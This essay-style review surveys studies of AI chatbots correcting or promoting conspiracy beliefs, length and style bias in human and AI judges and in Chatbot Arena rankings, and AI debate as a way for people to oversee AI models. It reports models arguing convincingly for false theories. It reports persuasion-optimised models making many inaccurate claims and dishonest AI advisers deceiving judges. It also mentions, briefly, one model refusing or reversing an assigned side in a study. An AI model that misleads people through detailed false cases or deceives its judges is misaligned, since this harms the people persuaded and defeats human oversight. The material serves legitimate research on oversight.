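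When told to be brief, the model mostly cut friendly remarks and attempts to find common ground, and kept nearly all of its emphasis on evidence. It made about a third fewer claims, but the proportion that were specific facts hardly changed. A 588-word rebuttal is still far longer than most conspiracy theories need to be. The experiment shows that a detailed correction can be cut by half without losing its effect, but it provides no evidence that a one-line denial would work.

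In the second experiment, the single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58% to 101%), so most of the benefit doesn't depend on letting people reply.

Long corrections changed people's confidence more often than they changed which side people took. In the first experiment, average belief after the usual conversation was still about 70 out of 100. Of those who had leaned towards the theory beforehand, 16.5% leaned against it afterwards in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second. But these people had chosen a theory they already found convincing, so someone judging the claim without a prior opinion should be easier to persuade.

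### Facts that answer the listener's reasons

More facts don't help if they aren't relevant to what a person believes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to reduce belief in conspiracy theories in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One group discussed their theory with an AI that argued against it, a second read a list of the known facts, and a third discussed something unrelated with the AI.

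The first experiment had 472 participants and the second 1,042. Arguing with the AI lowered belief by 7.0 points more than an unrelated conversation did after the attack on Trump, and by 7.5 points more after the killing of Kirk. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list lowered belief by only about a point. A list contains no explanation of how each fact counts against the reader's theory, and no replies to what the reader says. Since a single tailored message worked well in the other study, the missing connection to the reader's own reasons probably matters more than the missing replies.

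The AI had little evidence about the man who shot at Trump, because investigators had not established his motive. It relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older theories, and spent more time pointing out how little was known. A lack of evidence for a theory can also be a good argument against it, even without a complete rival explanation.

People's view of the speaker can also affect how persuasive a correction is. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI still reduced belief when people thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested only theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those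 who thought they were talking to a person. The AI had the same instructions in both groups, so much of the drop in the second group came from thinking they were talking to a person. Participants also considered the supposed human more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group, although the excluded people didn't differ in their initial belief.

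### The same method for the false side

In all these conversations, the side that was right had the evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.

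The case for the false theories was as detailed as the case against them. Participants thought it gave them more new information and rated its arguments slightly stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), though a later analysis of all four experiments found that the AI arguing against the theories was rated better overall. A fact-checking program rated 26.5% of the claims for the theories as false, and 11.8% of the claims against them. So people who can't check claims as they read may find a false theory convincing if it comes with enough apparent evidence.

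The truth had some advantage. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for one. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate information, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, and arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. This gap arose partly because the AI sometimes treated the theory as indefensible and argued against it instead. Even with accurate information, the AI could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The distance explanation of the seasons, which has a sound mechanism, can mislead in the same way.

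Other models varied widely in the fourth experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief substantially when told to argue for a theory, but GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. A listener who doesn't know a model's instructions therefore can't treat a lot of detail as a sign that its position is true.

### Rivals without labels

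In the same experiments, participants who had heard the case for a theory then received a correction, which comes close to hearing both sides. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came last and began by revealing that the AI had misled them, so participants no longer had to work out which side to believe.

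Most research on corrections shares this problem, because people see the false claim first and the correction second, and they know which is which. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports experiments in which 6,621 people in Britain, Italy and Germany rated true and false news posts, some with replies from other users calling them false. The replies lowered belief in both the false posts and the true ones. The researchers found no evidence that stronger corrections had a different effect from weaker ones. Corrections may therefore work partly because they call the other claim false, which either side in a dispute can do.

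Schmid and Betsch, in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, studied how audiences respond when someone disputes established science on vaccines or climate change and an advocate for science replies. The six experiments had almost 1,200 participants in total, according to The Psychologist. The advocate could give the facts or expose a misleading technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medical procedure is. Attitudes worsened when the denier went unanswered, and either reply reduced the damage. Combining the two was no more effective than using one, so a fuller answer had no clear advantage over a shorter one that addressed the claim.

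The follow-up, *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested whether adding more advocates for science reduces a denier's influence. In the first experiment, extra advocates made no clear difference overall, and there were only tentative signs that they helped when an advocate rebutted the denier. Extra support, like the irrelevant counterarguments and the list of facts about the shootings, seems to do little unless it addresses the false claim itself.

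Even here, the audience could probably tell which speaker represented mainstream science, and the researchers measured attitudes and intentions, such as willingness to vaccinate, rather than asking who was right. People also don't seem to learn from corrections how to recognize false claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) states in its full title that such conversations "build no lasting discernment skills". Someone who gives up one false claim after a good rebuttal may be no better prepared for the next, particularly if it comes with an equally detailed case and nobody labels it false.

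## People judging AI-written answers and AI debates

Chatbots usually explain their answers, but nothing marks an answer as true or false. To learn what makes people believe these answers, researchers ask a model questions with known answers and show people its responses. They can make an explanation longer while keeping the same answer, or add errors to it at the same length.

### Longer explanations of right and wrong answers

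In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people in the United States estimated the probability that each answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o was correct. They had little information besides the model's explanation. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and the models had answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

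The explanations came in three lengths. The shortest, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty. The short ones added a reason and typically ran 24 to 34 words, while the long ones typically ran 64 to 115. People's confidence rose with each increase in length.

Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but did not appear to help them tell the two apart. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if people were guessing. The figure was 54% for long explanations and 57% for answers given without a reason, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

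Both figures are low partly because the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure regardless of how likely each answer was to be right, so the wording was often misleading. Other participants read the models' ordinary explanations and scored about 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 75% and 78%. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at explanations whose stated certainty matched those probabilities, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which extra detail had not helped them do.

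People also overlook errors in thorough answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) reports a study in which only 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They missed wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, which the researchers attribute to how comprehensive and well articulated the answers were. Still, the programmers preferred the human answer in about 65% of comparisons. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

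### Short true answers against long false ones

Steyvers's participants saw one answer at a time, but Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, showed people two answers side by side and varied their accuracy and length. They had GPT-4 write answers of about 100 or 50 words to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Some answers contained errors, from wrong numbers to absurd advice like drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

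The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country but no special knowledge of the topics. They picked the better answer or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one kind of answer has a rating d points above another, its expected score against the other is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

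where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. Among crowd workers, long correct answers had a rating of 1091 and short answers with major errors had 937. The gap of 154 points gives the correct answer an expected score of 71%. The table applies the same formula to all four pairings.

| Correct answer | Answer with major errors | Correct answer's score, crowd workers | Correct answer's score, experts |
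|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 59% | 83% |
| Short | Short | 55% | 76% |
| Long | Short | 71% | 87% |
| Short | Long | 42% | 69% |

Length affected crowd workers' ratings more than accuracy did. Doubling an answer's length raised its rating by 88 to 121 points, while replacing major errors with correct information raised it by only 33 to 66. As a result, a short correct answer tended to lose to a long one with major errors. The experts gave more weight to accuracy than to length, although their ratings come from only 200 comparisons.

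Judges had to pick the better answer, which need not be the more accurate one. A 50-word answer about stress has room for fewer suggestions than a 100-word one, so preferring the longer answer is reasonable when both are sound. But this can't fully explain the preference, because Wu and Aji also had judges rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, and the crowd workers' judgments did not significantly improve. Some crowd workers may not have read closely, since their choices agreed with the experts' hardly more often than chance.

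The longer answers in this experiment mostly offered more advice of the same kind. They were no harder to follow than the short ones, so the results are about length rather than complexity. A true answer that needs several steps of reasoning might do worse than these long true answers.

### Votes for chatbots

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a rating website, ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. A model could rise in the ranking by writing longer or more attractively formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, therefore began to correct for an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists.

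The ranking method gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two models' strengths. The correction adds terms for style:

ln(odds that A wins) = (A's strength − B's strength) + w × (A's extra length) + similar terms for formatting

The votes determine both the weight w and the models' strengths. If two models are equally strong but one writes enough extra text to make the length term 0.2, that model will win about 55% of the votes. The correction attributes its lead to length instead of strength.

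Arena, as the site is now called, reports that style had a strong effect on the 2024 ranking. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Those models are long out of date, but the problem also affects other models and sites. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another public leaderboard, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

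The changes in ranking reflect both length and formatting, so they don't show how much length matters alone. The correction may also remove some credit for real quality, because longer answers often contain more useful information. A vote records only which answer someone liked, so even a perfectly corrected ranking could put a persuasive model above a truthful one.

People don't always want more text, either. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) analysed the reasons raters gave for preferring one AI-written answer to another. Non-experts were much more likely than experts to mention conciseness, and they preferred short, direct answers even when these might be incomplete. They also liked specific details. Experts mentioned completeness about twice as often as non-experts, probably because a reader has to know a subject to notice what an answer leaves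 out.

### Conversations packed with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what the extra words contain. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain said how much they agreed with a political statement, and most then discussed it with one of 19 AI models that tried to change their minds. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values.

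The most effective strategy was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The strategies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims caused the difference. But it is consistent with the results of the AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, which lost most of their effect when the model had to avoid evidence.

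Models that made more claims also tended to be less accurate. An automated check, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it had other instructions. Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy had 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

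The inaccurate claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that making a larger number of inaccurate claims was more persuasive. They also told one model to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive. That was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

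A model that has to produce many claims may run out of facts it has learned. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models add more speculative details as their answers get longer, and so make more errors. A reader who takes detail as a sign of knowledge could therefore be most impressed where the model is least reliable.

Nobody argued back in these conversations, and political opinions have no correct answer to check the result against. In AI debate, the false side faces an opponent and the questions are about matters of fact.

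### How an AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A typical debate runs as follows:

1. The organisers choose a question with two rival answers, such as whether summer is hot because Earth is nearer the Sun or because its axis is tilted.
2. They give each answer to one copy of the same AI model, which has to defend it whether or not it is true.
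3. Both copies write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. Each copy reads what the other wrote and replies, usually until both have had three turns.
5. A judge who doesn't know the answer reads the exchange and picks a side.

If the organisers use debate to train the model, they reward the copy that wins. They hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best way to win is to tell the truth.

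Whether this works depends on what the judge can follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that adversarial persuasion "demands high judge capability", and a true answer may demand more of it than a false one. Suppose the case for the true answer has ten steps and the judge has a 95% chance of following each of them. The chance of following all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

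so about four judges in ten would get lost somewhere. The false answer may need only one step, such as the observation that fires are hotter close up. Judges might also lean towards simplicity from the start. If the 4-to-1 head start for a single cause carried over to debates, a debater with a more complex true answer would need evidence four times as probable under that answer as under its rival just to draw level.

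The debate about the seasons should be easier. The debater arguing for Earth's tilt doesn't have to explain the geometry, because pointing out that Australia has winter in July is enough to refute the claim that seasons depend on Earth's distance from the sun. A judge is more likely to reject a true answer when the flaw in the false one is also hard to explain. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", in which an honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step because there are so many steps. In that case the false side is the complicated one, and a judge who distrusted complexity would do better.

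### Debates with human judges

In the first experiments, debates about hard reading questions often left judges no more accurate than simpler methods did, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had more success with human debaters, who could read and quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates, compared with 74% of the time in a condition called consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can ask questions. Dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of these errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

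Debate had no such lead when AI models argued instead of people (78%, compared with 80% for consultancy). The AI debaters of 2023 used the story poorly and quoted it less than half as much as the human debaters did.

Researchers have since tried again with better models. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again used questions about stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The table shows how often judges were right. The baseline is judges' accuracy without any help in the study by Khan and colleagues, and their accuracy before the debate in the other two.

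| Study | Judges of the debates | Baseline | After debate | After consultancy | Limit on each debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained people | 60% | 88% | 78% | 150 words a turn, three turns |
| Rahman and colleagues | 51 people with mainstream or sceptical views | 63% | 70% | 60% (61% before) | Three turns, no word limit mentioned |
| Carro and colleagues | Non-experts, one debate each | 41% | 58% | 49% (51% before) | 100 words a turn, three turns |

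Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the other judges and explained their judgments best. A tool also showed the judges which quotations from the story were genuine. The researchers warn that without it, a debater could have invented a different story in which the false answer was right. The figure of 88% therefore applies to disputes in which the judge can trust the quotations, though not necessarily the arguments. Advisers in the consultancy condition could write 300 words a turn, twice as much as each debater. Judges therefore read up to 900 words in either condition, so debate's lead can't come from giving them more to read. When judges of debates went wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

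Rahman's judges had no such tool. Half of the 68 people recruited held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed, for example, that masks and vaccines don't work. One claim GPT-4o argued for or against was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The model could cite real websites, including unreliable ones that supported the false side, but judges had to rely on what it wrote about them.

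In consultancy sessions, where judges heard from a lone adviser, only 49% of those who began with the right answer kept it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all their consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of their debates. Hearing the other side evidently helped people keep right answers.

The comparison between debate and consultancy isn't quite fair, because all 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, partly because they had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned clearly. So the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful. This doesn't undermine the rise from 63% to 70% within the debates, but less careful judges might have gained less.

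Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions on subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who heard a single adviser ended only 9 points lower than those who read a debate, and with under a hundred people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Two further groups, who read debates before discussing them with others, provide better evidence. Averaged over all three groups that read debates, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 58% straight after it. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, since people who were at least 75% sure after the debate were right 74% of the time.

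In all three studies, people judged better after a debate than before it or without it. The gain was largest where judges could trust the quotations. It was much smaller for scientific claims, where judges had to decide which debater's facts to believe.

### What equal word limits leave out

Khan et al. and Carro et al. each gave both debaters the same word limit, and Rahman et al. gave both the same number of turns. Carro et al. also wrote each false statement to match the true one in length and detail. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one was that it had never managed to start a fusion reaction.

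Equal length limits are a sensible way to test whether truth gives a debater an advantage, because neither side can win just by writing more. These experiments therefore don't compare short answers with long ones, and they hardly compare simple answers with complex ones either. Carro and colleagues call their questions "structurally simple" because the difficulty lay in unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning.

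An equal word limit could still favour a simple falsehood. With three turns of 100 words, a debater who can state the false answer in 30 words has 270 left to attack the true one. If the true answer takes 250 words to explain, its debater has only 50 left to reply. Testing whether this matters would require comparing questions whose true answers need different amounts of explanation, or giving the honest debater more words in some debates and fewer in others. No experiment with human judges appears to have done either. Wu and Aji's experiment comes closest. It varied the truth and length of answers independently, but the answers never responded to each other.

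Khan and colleagues varied length with an AI judge by telling debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo favoured the longer ones, even when they were worse. Such judges often replace people because they are cheap, and a preference for length was common among them. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, though it rated long answers with major errors well below both. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this preference in a ranking that relies on AI judges, by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* traces the preference to the amount of information in an answer, which grows with length, and separates this from qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness.

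Other researchers want to spare the judge the long argument. Khan and colleagues point out that the original 2018 proposal was stricter than the debates people have judged since. It required the judge to decide only one small part of the dispute, and that part would settle the rest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has a similar aim, but its AI systems cooperate instead of competing, and they reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In the dispute about the seasons, the judge might only have to look up the temperature in Sydney in July.

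Small checks can go wrong too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to come from the particular task. They would be close to zero for a temperature in Sydney, but a judge checking a step in the geometry of sunlight might get it wrong quite often.
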